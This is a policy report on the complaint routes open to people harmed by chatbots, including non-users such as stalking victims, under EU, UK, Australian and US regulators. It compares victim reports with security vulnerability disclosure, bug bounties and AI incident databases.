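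Whether blocking is enough depends partly on whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it doesn't, so people have rights over what the chatbot writes about them but not over the model. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said the answer depends on the model and on how easily someone could extract the data. If Hamburg is right, Holmen may already have most of what he can demand. The dispute matters more to someone whose false criminal record reappears whenever a user rewords the question.

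The woman whose ex-partner emailed her a fake psychological assessment could use the same law to ask OpenAI for a copy of the data it holds about her. OpenAI would have one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. If it said it couldn't find the chat, or refused because of her ex-partner's rights, she could complain to the authority, which could check whether OpenAI was right.

She would have more trouble using the GDPR against the man himself, because it doesn't cover "purely personal or household" activity. Sending the assessment to her managers may go beyond that, but keeping it on his computer probably doesn't.

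Either complaint could take longer to resolve than the harassment lasts. An EU procedural law generally gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision in a cross-border case, and up to 12 more if the case is complex, but it applies only from April 2027.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rule on who may complain. Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI products (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). Complainants don't need to have an account or to have been harmed themselves.

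The authority's duties in return are much vaguer. It must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, describes the right similarly in *Obligations regarding other AI systems*. Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, a remedy or an answer by a certain date. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page gives the reason, which is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm.

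In the European Union, the right authority depends on who made the underlying model. Since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has given the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These generally include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms and search engines, a category that also includes ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as an app that a small company builds on someone else's model.

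The AI Office takes complaints through an online form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that affected people can use the form without any professional connection to the company. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents, but must give their names, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the breach. The form produces a reference number. The AI Office promises to tell people if their complaint falls outside its remit, but doesn't promise to tell them the outcome if it falls within it.

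The law says the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint, but does not require it to. If a national authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. A non-user with strong evidence could therefore also ask her national authority to make such a request, although the AI Office would reply to the authority and not to her.

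In an investigation, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI system and fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. It can order the company to keep any data needed to assess whether it broke the Act, which might save chats that the company would otherwise delete. The Office must publish decisions that find a breach, so other victims could learn from them. The company gets access to the case file, apart from confidential information, so a complainant in danger has reason to ask which of her details the company will see.

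The main difficulty for most non-users is finding a breach to complain about. The AI Act has no general rule against a chatbot helping a man write a cruel report about his ex-partner. Since December 2026, companies have had to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from older systems too (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If the PDF of the report had no such mark, the ex-partner could perhaps complain about that. In theory, OpenAI could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine would not make her safer.

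### The nudification ban

For sexual images, a new EU prohibition took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate part of the ban covers child sexual abuse material.

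A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse". The regulation's introduction lists systems for receiving and acting on notices among the possible measures.

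Those words give a victim's report legal weight even if nobody has posted the picture. Suppose a man uses a general-purpose chatbot to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph and shows her the result on his phone. She has no web address to put in a notice to a platform. But if she reports him to the developer and the same method still works three months later, her report is evidence that the developer doesn't correct reported misuse. She should keep a copy and send it to the AI Office with her complaint.

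The AI Office could then make the developer fix the system or withdraw it from the market, but the ban gives her no personal right to have the picture deleted. The regulation leaves remedies for individuals to national law. The ban may not apply to the colleague, because it covers "deployers" who use a system to make such images, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. She would need the police or a court to take action against him.

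The ban also excludes pictures that don't show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would probably help the schoolteacher whom Grok depicted in a bunny suit no more than the American Take It Down Act would.

Early enforcement looks poor. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Indicator, which published the article, tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. This doesn't prove that every site was breaking the law, because the photograph didn't show a real person who could refuse consent. But the sites' main precaution seems to be asking users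 to tick a box confirming they have consent, which a stalker could do falsely.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes and anyone can download. Complaints about such sites should go to national authorities, since the sites' owners did not make the model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* confirms that these authorities have their own procedures for systems the AI Office does not oversee.

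A victim may struggle to find the right regulator. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* names contact points in only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional. The list includes Italy but not Germany. It is undated, so more countries may have named an authority since. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* had already warned about missing enforcement powers while the ban on AI nudifiers was going through Parliament.

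The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky points out that large companies face the higher of the two, while small ones face the lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000, so an order to shut it down would matter more than the fine.

### Is a non-user a "recipient of the service"?

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that oversees the Digital Services Act. Under Article 53, "recipients of the service", and organisations acting for them, can complain to the coordinator in the country where they live. The coordinator must assess the complaint and, where appropriate, pass it to the coordinator in the company's home country. Both sides have a right to be heard and to learn the complaint's status, in line with national law.

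The Act defines a recipient as anyone who uses the service, in particular to look for information or make it accessible. The definition doesn't require an account. A woman who opens her ex-partner's public post, or a ChatGPT conversation he has shared by link, is looking at information on the service, so she probably qualifies. A woman who was only emailed a PDF has a weaker claim because she hasn't used the service.

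She could point to Articles 20 and 21, which give rights to recipients "including" people who have submitted a notice. That wording suggests that sending OpenAI a notice makes her a recipient. OpenAI could answer that the legislators left those words out of Article 53, presumably for a reason. Her reading makes more sense, because Article 16 entitles any individual who submits a notice to a decision on it, and that right does little for her if she can't complain when no decision comes. No published ruling appears to settle the point.

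A coordinator can investigate a company without a formal complaint, so it could use her letter under either reading. The narrow reading would mainly deny her the right to be heard and to learn what happened. She could also become a recipient just by asking ChatGPT a question, so it is hard to see what the narrow reading would achieve.

If she complains that OpenAI never answered her notice, the case will probably go to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI has its European base there. The European Commission can also act, now that it has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Either could fine OpenAI and order it to fix a faulty reporting system. But they judge whether a company follows the Act, and would not normally decide what should happen to her stalker. Article 53 sets no deadline for resolving a complaint.

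### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

eSafety is the closest thing to a regulator designed for the person harmed. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, it takes individual complaints about intimate images shared without consent, serious online abuse of adults and cyberbullying of children. The complainant doesn't need an account with the service, and somebody she has authorised can complain for her.

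Victims can report intimate images directly to eSafety, including deepfakes and images that someone has only threatened to post. eSafety can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours. It often asks informally first, since many services comply without an order.

eSafety received 9,060 reports of image-based abuse in the year to June 2023, more than twice the 4,169 of the year before. Sexual extortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish a victim's pictures, accounted for much of the increase. These totals are more than three years old and count reports, not removals, so they show that people use the scheme but not how often it works.

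People who ignore an order can face heavy penalties, but enforcement can be slow. In September 2025, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of Australian women, almost two years after eSafety started the case.

eSafety has also had some success with the tools themselves. After it warned a British company behind three popular nudification services, the company withdrew them from Australia in November 2025. This is encouraging for the EU ban, although the company blocked one country and did not close its services.

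The rules on abuse of adults are stricter. The victim must first complain to the service and give it 48 hours to act. The material must also be menacing, harassing or offensive, and an ordinary reasonable person must conclude that somebody probably intended it to cause the victim serious harm. This intent condition is hard to meet. In July 2025 a tribunal cancelled an order requiring X to remove a post insulting a transgender man, because it wasn't satisfied that the post met the condition. The decision protects people from regulatory overreach, but it also means that eSafety must turn away many people who have good reason to be upset.

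The definition of abuse is wide enough to include emails, so in principle eSafety could take a complaint about the fake psychological assessment. The ex-partner might say that he believed the report and was trying to help. Even if eSafety rejected this defence, it could do little, because its main power is to have material removed. Removing the PDF from the woman's inbox would achieve nothing, although removing it from her managers' inboxes might help a little if they had not yet read it. The adult scheme doesn't let eSafety order him to stop writing.

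The chat that produced the PDF is further outside the Act's scope. The Act treats material as posted when someone makes it accessible to other people or delivers it to them, and a private conversation with ChatGPT does neither.

### Ofcom

Ofcom looks for patterns in complaints that might justify an investigation. Unlike eSafety, it doesn't settle individual complaints or order the removal of particular posts. Many complaints that a reporting form rejects people without accounts could be very useful to Ofcom, but the people who sent them might hear nothing about their own reports.

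Since the end of 2025, organisations that meet certain criteria have also been able to send Ofcom "super-complaints" about dangers that affect many people. This route suits non-users unusually well because the law covers significant harm to "members of the public" as well as to users. A stalking charity could collect cases like Jane Doe's and argue that a type of service exposes people to harassment by its users. Ofcom must check that the organisation is eligible and respond to the substance of the complaint within roughly four months. But a complaint about private chats would probably fall outside the Online Safety Act.

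People in Britain can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office if an AI system is used to make a decision about them. The office enforces Britain's version of the GDPR and can order a company to correct or erase personal data. Since June 2026, companies have also had to run their own procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

### The United States

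Anyone can also report a company to the US Federal Trade Commission, including people who don't use the company's chatbot. The FTC says it can't resolve individual reports. It adds them to Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies across the country can search, and uses them to look for patterns.

*Wired* magazine asked the FTC for every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Many were about ordinary consumer problems such as cancelling a subscription. The mother who wrote about her son's delusions was one of a small group describing severe psychological harm. Relatives have therefore tried complaining to the FTC, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common such harm is, because a frightened relative may not think of contacting a consumer agency.

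In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots. It is unclear whether complaints from the public prompted the orders. The inquiry can inform later enforcement but doesn't provide a remedy for anyone who complained.

American law might allow the FTC to do more for non-users. The agency can act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury to "consumers", and it has not limited that word to a company's customers. SpyFone, for example, sold an app that customers, including stalkers, used to secretly monitor other people's phones. To protect the people being monitored, the FTC banned the company from the surveillance business in 2021 and ordered it to delete the data it had collected and notify the phones' owners.

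The FTC would have a much weaker case over ChatGPT than over an app made for secret surveillance, because ChatGPT has many harmless uses. It would probably have to show that OpenAI's handling of reports caused serious harm that victims could not avoid, and that any benefits did not outweigh that harm. Still, the SpyFone order is a useful precedent because it required a company to warn people who had never been its customers.

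State attorneys general take complaints too. Many of their offices forward a consumer's complaint to the company and ask for a reply, which may get a neglected report to someone senior. But they act for the state and don't become the complainant's lawyer. In January 2026 California's attorney general, who was investigating Grok, invited residents to file complaints if Grok had depicted them in sexual images. No office appears to publish how many complaints about chatbots come from non-users.

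Attorneys general can also jointly press companies to change their practices. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about chatbots that encourage delusions. They asked the companies to publish timelines for responding to harmful outputs and to notify users who had seen them. Non-users, such as the mother of a user who had seen a harmful output, would not get that notice.

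### The routes compared

| Authority | Who may complain? | About what? | Must it answer? | Can it order relief for one person? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and national AI authorities | Anyone | Breaches of the AI Act, including the nudification ban | The AI Office says if a complaint is outside its remit. National procedures vary | No specific power to | No deadline for answering a complainant |
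| EU data protection authorities | The person whose data is involved | Inaccurate data or other breaches of the GDPR | Yes, on progress and outcome | Yes, correction or erasure | News due within three months. Holmen's case has taken more than 20 months |
| EU Digital Services Coordinators | "Recipients of the service" and bodies acting for them | Breaches of the Digital Services Act | On status, under national law | Not normally | No deadline |
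| eSafety, Australia | The victim or somebody she authorises | Intimate images, serious abuse of adults, cyberbullying of children | No fixed deadline for a reply | Yes, removal | Usually 24 hours once it issues an order |
| Ofcom, Britain | Anyone, with super-complaints from eligible bodies | Services under the Online Safety Act | Only to super-complaints | No | About four months for a super-complaint |
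| FTC, United States | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive practices and failures to remove intimate images | No | Not through an individual complaint | No deadline |
| US state attorneys general | Usually anyone dealing with a company in the state | Mainly consumer protection | Varies | Sometimes they mediate | Varies |

A woman whose intimate image is online has the best options, especially in Australia. Someone defamed by a chatbot has a good legal claim in Europe if she can wait.

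These schemes barely cover private harassment by email. A data protection authority could make OpenAI erase what it holds about the woman, and eSafety could in theory order the removal of an abusive email, but none of these regulators can make the man stop, so she would need the police or a restraining order.

No regulator in the table offers an emergency service for a person threatened by a user in a private chat. The chat contains data about her, so the GDPR may apply, but she can hardly complain about a threat she has never seen. If she does learn of it, three months is too long to wait for an update on her complaint.

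A relative who watches a user become delusional can't get an individual remedy from any of these regulators either. If the user is an adult, the data in the chats is mostly his, so he would normally have to make the data protection complaint himself or authorise someone else to do it.

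## What would change if harm reports were handled like security flaws?

A researcher who reports a security flaw in a company's software normally gets a case number and updates, and if the company does nothing, a neutral organisation can publish the flaw anyway. That is more than Jane Doe got when she reported her stalker to OpenAI, and harassment victims could benefit from all of it. But security teams often work to deadlines of weeks or months, and they confirm a report by making the software fail again, which a victim usually can't help them do.

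### How researchers report a software flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and keeps quiet while the maker repairs it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and companies, lists the phases of this process in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking app shows patients each other's records. Based on those phases, the case would go roughly as follows.

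1. The researcher looks for the company's security contact. Some companies publish one in a standard file on their website.
2. The company acknowledges the report, and the case gets a number that everyone quotes from then on.
3. Staff reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real, and decide how urgent it is.
4. The company repairs the app. It often has about 90 days. In 2024, for example, OpenAI aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days of a report.
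5. The company and the researcher publish the flaw and the fix, and clinics install the new version.

If the company doesn't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm Mindgard asks companies to acknowledge its reports within seven days. If it gets no reply after at least three attempts over at least 30 days, it may turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

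CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, according to its *Request Guidelines*. It forwards the report to the company, without the researcher's name if the researcher prefers. It publishes the flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if no fix exists, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. If the company disagrees with CERT/CC, CERT/CC also publishes the company's position. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

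CERT/CC argues for publishing flaws because people who find them often feel they must go public to force a repair when there is no orderly way to publish. Brian Crecente went public in much the same way when he complained on X about a Character.AI bot based on his niece.

The law increasingly supports the disclosure of security flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found outside disclosure made companies release fixes much faster.

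### Safe harbour

Researchers also need protection from the companies they report to, because testing a system can break its terms of service or a computer crime law. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who research flaws in good faith. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over such research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop.

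A researcher can lose the account she needs for her work even if the company has promised not to sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. The paper therefore asks AI companies to promise not to suspend good-faith researchers, as well as not to sue them, and argues that a company should not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith.

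OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of that proposal. But a year later, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). HackerOne (2026), which runs disclosure programmes for other companies, has since published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It is unclear how many chatbot developers have adopted it. Under the bug bounty rules it published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic still decides "in our sole determination" who acted in good faith.

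### Extending the system to AI

Longpre and several of the same colleagues had already criticised fragmented AI reporting channels in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. That paper also informed their broad definition of a flaw, which includes any behaviour that lets someone violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that writes fake psychological assessments of private people could qualify, even without a security breach.

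*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres for AI that would send standardised reports to everyone who needs them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. It is an online form that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems, which collected between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

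A harassment victim could use much of this form. She could report harm that has already happened, choose "Harassment/abuse/intimidation" as the type, and answer "unknown" when asked which AI system was involved. Only six fields are required. The form stores nothing by default, but she could download the finished report and take it to the police.

Sending one report to many companies would help someone who has received a cruel letter from a stalker and can't tell which chatbot wrote it. But if she sent the report to ten developers, at least nine of them would probably learn about her stalker unnecessarily.

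Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including developers, academics, security specialists and a child protection organisation, but their list includes no stalking or domestic violence organisation. The people who tested early versions of the form were security researchers reporting flaws they had found themselves. Several partners, from a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to connecting their systems to it. Nobody has yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. Agreeing to receive reports also does not commit a developer to act on them.

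### Would a bug bounty programme take her report?

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Suppose the woman whose ex-partner emailed her a fake psychological assessment sent it to such a programme.

Anthropic would turn down her report because harmful content is out of scope for its main programme. She couldn't use its safety email address either, because she can't replicate the chat. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company also pays up to $35,000 for some model safety findings, but these concern ways of extracting dangerous biological information. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

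OpenAI comes closer to accepting it. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that are not security flaws. Most of its categories concern AI agents that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI's own secrets, and ways around account controls. OpenAI may also consider, case by case, other flaws that offer "direct paths to user harm" if the researcher can suggest a specific remedy. But the woman was not harmed as a user, and the remedy she most wants is for OpenAI to stop a particular man.

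Under the rules on account controls, a researcher who shows how banned users can get back into ChatGPT may earn a reward, while a victim who reports that her banned stalker has got back in has to use the ordinary form.

Google excluded content problems from the bounty programme it launched for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the company said a reward programme was not "the right format" for these problems, although it encourages people to report them elsewhere. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. Taken literally, that rule would exclude most harassment, since people can harass others without AI. It would also exclude Doe's complaint that ChatGPT let her stalker produce far more material than he could have written alone.

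None of the three companies appears to have a category for people reporting their own injury. Smaller companies are often worse. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents in their sample, but only about 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems.

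The companies' reasons included that the behaviour was expected, had no security impact, or couldn't be reproduced consistently. These are decent reasons for not paying a bounty, because a security engineer can't patch unkind text the way she patches a flaw in a login page, but they don't explain why the person reporting it should get worse service.

People who report harmful content are often promised less than researchers who report security flaws. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a researcher's bug report within three business days, but makes no such promise about its public form for harmful content. OpenAI's security programme has procedures for sharing reports with other organisations and eventually making them public. Longpre and colleagues found neither procedure for OpenAI's content form, which a stalking victim would use.

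### A researcher and a victim

| | Security researcher | Stalking victim |
|---|---|---|
| What is the report about? | Software | A person's conduct, and perhaps the chatbot's behaviour |
| Can the reporter reproduce the problem? | Usually | Rarely, because the chat is in somebody else's account |
| Can the reporter wait? | Often for weeks or months | Sometimes not until morning |
| Can the reporter keep quiet meanwhile? | Usually | No, she may need to tell the police, her family and her employer |
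| What is a second report of the same problem worth? | Usually little | A lot, especially from another victim |
| What does a false report cost? | Mostly staff time | An innocent user may lose an account or face the police |
| Is there a reward? | Sometimes | No |

The security timetable would have been too slow for Doe. If CERT/CC had handled her notice of 13 November 2025 like a software flaw, it would have published on 28 December. The threats she describes began two days after her notice and ended with the man's arrest in January, before a 90-day repair period would have expired.

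However, security teams respond faster when someone is already exploiting a flaw. Most stalking reports describe harm that is happening now, so by the same standard they would belong in the fastest queue.

Reproduction is less of an obstacle if the developer separates the two complaints in a report like Doe's, one about the man and one about the documents ChatGPT wrote for him. Nobody can reproduce the man's behaviour, but OpenAI's staff or an outside researcher can test ChatGPT. They could ask it for a clinical report on an invented woman, based only on an angry ex-boyfriend's account, and count how often it wrote one.

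Companies would have to choose carefully how often a problem must recur in testing for them to accept it. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts one kind of attack on AI agents only if it works at least half the time. Suppose a chatbot wrote an abusive report in 30% of attempts. That would fall below the threshold, but a man who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one such report, assuming each attempt was independent.

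A developer could therefore open two cases from one email. The case about the man would go to the urgent queue. The case about the chatbot could follow the slower security timetable, and researchers could publish the results without mentioning the victim.

Some faults in a chatbot become visible only when many people report them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting individual experiences over time and acting when a pattern appears, much as the US government collects reports of possible vaccine side effects. One wife's account of her husband's delusions can't show that the chatbot caused them, but forty similar accounts after the same software update would give the developer good reason to investigate. Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

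Bug bounty programmes have little use for repeat reports. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, which makes sense when one repair fixes the problem for everyone. If a team handling harassment reports closed later ones as duplicates, it might discard a second woman's evidence about the same man.

### What to leave out

CERT/CC advises companies to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well. An AI developer should trust a person who reports being stalked by a user enough to answer quickly and preserve the chats. It needs more evidence before it bans the accused user, because a harm report, unlike a report of a software flaw, can wrong the person it accuses.

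Secrecy is the worst part of the security process to copy for harm reports. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw without its written agreement. That is sensible if criminals could use the flaw, but a victim must be free to show her evidence to the police, a lawyer or the perpetrator's other targets at any time.

Companies also refuse safe harbour to researchers who make threats, because some people demand money to keep a flaw quiet. But if a frightened woman tells a developer that she will go to the newspapers unless it closes her stalker's account, the developer shouldn't treat her message as extortion.

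Bug bounties wouldn't transfer well to harm reports either. Paying for each upheld harassment report would give people a reason to invent reports, and most victims want help more than money.

### What to copy

An acknowledgement deadline would be easy to add, but it wouldn't have changed much for Doe, because OpenAI's one reply came faster than Anthropic promises to answer a researcher. She needed a second, later deadline for OpenAI to tell her whether it had reached a decision.

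A case number would help if OpenAI attached it to the account as well as the email. If the August weapons flag, the man's own messages and Doe's notice had shared one number, anyone opening her report would have seen the other two warnings. She could also have given the number to the police officer she copied in.

App makers could also forward harm reports. Many apps run on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either pass relevant flaw reports to the model's developer or tell researchers where to send them. An app maker should ask a victim's permission before passing on anything that identifies her.

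A safe harbour for victims would be a company's promise not to punish honest reports, even those that contain mistakes. Ashley St. Clair's allegation that X retaliated against her shows why such a promise might matter. It should also protect a woman who pastes her stalker's threats into a chatbot to ask what they mean. The promise would bind only the company, so it wouldn't stop a stalker from suing his victim for defamation.

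Victims would gain most from a coordinator. This could be a new body or an existing victims' organisation with more money, and it would need a named contact at each developer. CERT/CC is the wrong body because it handles software vulnerabilities and doesn't employ caseworkers for stalking victims. The coordinator could relay a report without the victim's name. CERT/CC can do this for researchers who fear retaliation, according to its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. For threats, the coordinator should step in if the developer hasn't replied within a day or two, rather than waiting Mindgard's 30 days.

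The coordinator wouldn't be able to read the chats, so it couldn't tell whether a developer had judged a user correctly. It could still ask whether the company had found the account, whether a person had reviewed it, and when the victim would get a decision. To answer, a company that had lost the report in a support inbox would have to look for it.

If the developer still gave no answer, the coordinator could publish the case with the victim's consent. A security notice describes the flaw so that people can protect themselves, but a detailed notice about a stalker might identify the victim and enrage the stalker. The coordinator could instead publish only a timeline of the report: "A non-user reported harassment in November. The developer acknowledged the report within two days. After 45 days it had not said whether it had found the account." The coordinator should print the developer's reply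 underneath, as CERT/CC does.

Such a notice would put less pressure on a company than a security notice does. Leaving a security flaw unrepaired endangers the company's customers, who may leave, whereas ignoring a harassment report endangers somebody who may never have been a customer, so the company risks mainly its reputation. One anonymous notice might not trouble OpenAI much, but thirty in a year would be harder to dismiss, particularly if a regulator was reading them.

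## Do incident databases and mandatory incident reports help the person harmed?

Incident databases and mandatory incident reports rarely help the person already harmed. They exist to help companies, regulators and researchers prevent future cases, and nobody who runs them is responsible for responding to victims. They may still help a victim indirectly, for example if her lawyer can use them to show that a developer ignored earlier cases like hers.

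According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), research on AI governance generally supports incident reporting, but proposals conflict over its goals and design. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found only two active incident collections that relied on reports from the public.

### How Doe's case entered the OECD monitor

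The entry on Jane Doe's lawsuit against OpenAI in the OECD's incident monitor is dated 10 April 2026, the day after she sued and 148 days after she emailed the company to report her stalker. The monitor could hardly have picked up her case sooner, because it finds incidents in the news and her email was private.

The monitor is almost entirely automated, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as of September 2025. A news service groups articles about the same event. Two of OpenAI's language models then classify the event as an incident (AI led to actual harm), a hazard (AI plausibly could lead to harm), or neither. A third OpenAI model writes the summary and labels from three of the articles, so an OpenAI model summarised a lawsuit against OpenAI if the OECD still used these models in April 2026.

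The OECD does not verify the news it relies on, and warns that entries may contain errors. The summary in its entry on Doe first attributes the claims to her, but then states as fact that OpenAI "failed to restrict the user's access" despite repeated warnings. OpenAI had restricted it twice, for a day in August 2025 and again, by its own account, on 8 April. A note on why the case counts as an incident calls ChatGPT's responses "a direct causal factor in the harm", which Doe still has to prove in court.

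The entry lists the affected group as "Women" and the harms as psychological and reputational. Neither the labels nor the summary mentions the death threats. The summary also omits two statements that Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts, and one of Doe's lawyers said the man had threatened her since his release.

The OECD adds articles to an entry for only four days and says it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. News from the court hearing on 6 May would have come far too late to be added to the original entry. The OECD's method also does not include contacting the company or the victim. In September 2025 the OECD was developing a way for the public to submit incidents, but it is unclear whether people can use it yet.

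### Could she have submitted it herself?

Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, so the woman whose ex-partner emailed her a fake psychological assessment could try reporting it there long before any lawsuit.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five tests for editors: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. For the causal test, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. An editor might hesitate if a man used a chatbot to write a cruel letter, since he could have written one himself. But a document that looks like a clinician's report is harder to produce without a chatbot, and the database accepts cases of deliberate misuse.

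She would probably lack acceptable evidence, because the submission form asks for the web address of a source and her PDF is in her inbox. Editors prefer court filings, official documents and news reports. They also accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. She would therefore have to sue, interest a journalist, or post publicly about a man who frightens her, and posting could put her in more danger.

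The editors then check her submission against the source, but they don't investigate whether the source is right. They follow more careful rules than the OECD's software does. A claim from a pending lawsuit needs a word such as "allegedly", and an incident should be dated to when the harm happened, with the lawsuit's date used only as a fallback, so Doe's case would probably carry a date in 2025.

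AIAAIC, another public collection, asks for similar evidence. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires the sender's real name and links to "high quality, trusted" coverage or research. The sender must also name the organisation that made or used the AI system, though naming the system itself is optional. This can be hard for someone who can't tell which chatbot wrote a letter. AIAAIC promises to keep submissions confidential, which makes reporting to it safer than posting on a social network.

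Collections that focus on vulnerabilities are even less suitable for her. The Agent Incident Registry, on the website of the security company Enkrypt AI, covers problems and flaws in AI agents. In *Submit an incident*, the registry's staff ask for a source they can fetch and a sentence confirming what happened. They would probably reject a chatbot's essay about her as outside the registry's scope. She would have a better case if her ex-partner had set up an agent to email her managers a new essay every morning and somebody had published an account of it.

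| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit? | Anyone | Nobody as of September 2025 | Anyone who gives a real name and email address | Anyone with a source |
| What evidence? | A source with a web address | News articles | Links to trusted coverage or research | A source that staff can fetch |
| Who checks it? | Editors, against the source | Language models | Reviewers, against AIAAIC's criteria | The registry, against the source |
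| Does the developer get a say? | It may publish a response | No step for this | Unclear | Unclear |
| Can a victim correct or remove an entry? | No procedure in the editors' guide | No procedure in the published method | Unclear | Unclear |
| What happens next? | Editors may add later reports and responses | Software adds articles for four days | Accepted cases join the repository | Verified cases get an ID, and the rest go into quarantine |

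### Names and corrections

A public record can expose a victim. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the harmed group first and to name a person only when it materially improves the record. If a local newspaper names an elderly scam victim, the entry should list only "elderly scam victims". People who go public as plaintiffs are more likely to appear by name. One AI Incident Database entry, based on a news story about a lawsuit, names a California man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT fuelled his delusions.

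Editors also store the complete text of each source and must not rewrite it. This preserves evidence when a web page disappears, but if a stalking victim persuades a newspaper to delete the name of her town from an article, the database may still hold the old version. She would have to find the copy and ask for a second deletion.

The guide tells editors to correct errors and to reconsider an entry if the evidence that AI was involved is discredited. But it has no procedure for a harmed person who wants a correction or removal. She could write to the general address on the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page, although the page lists it for collaboration.

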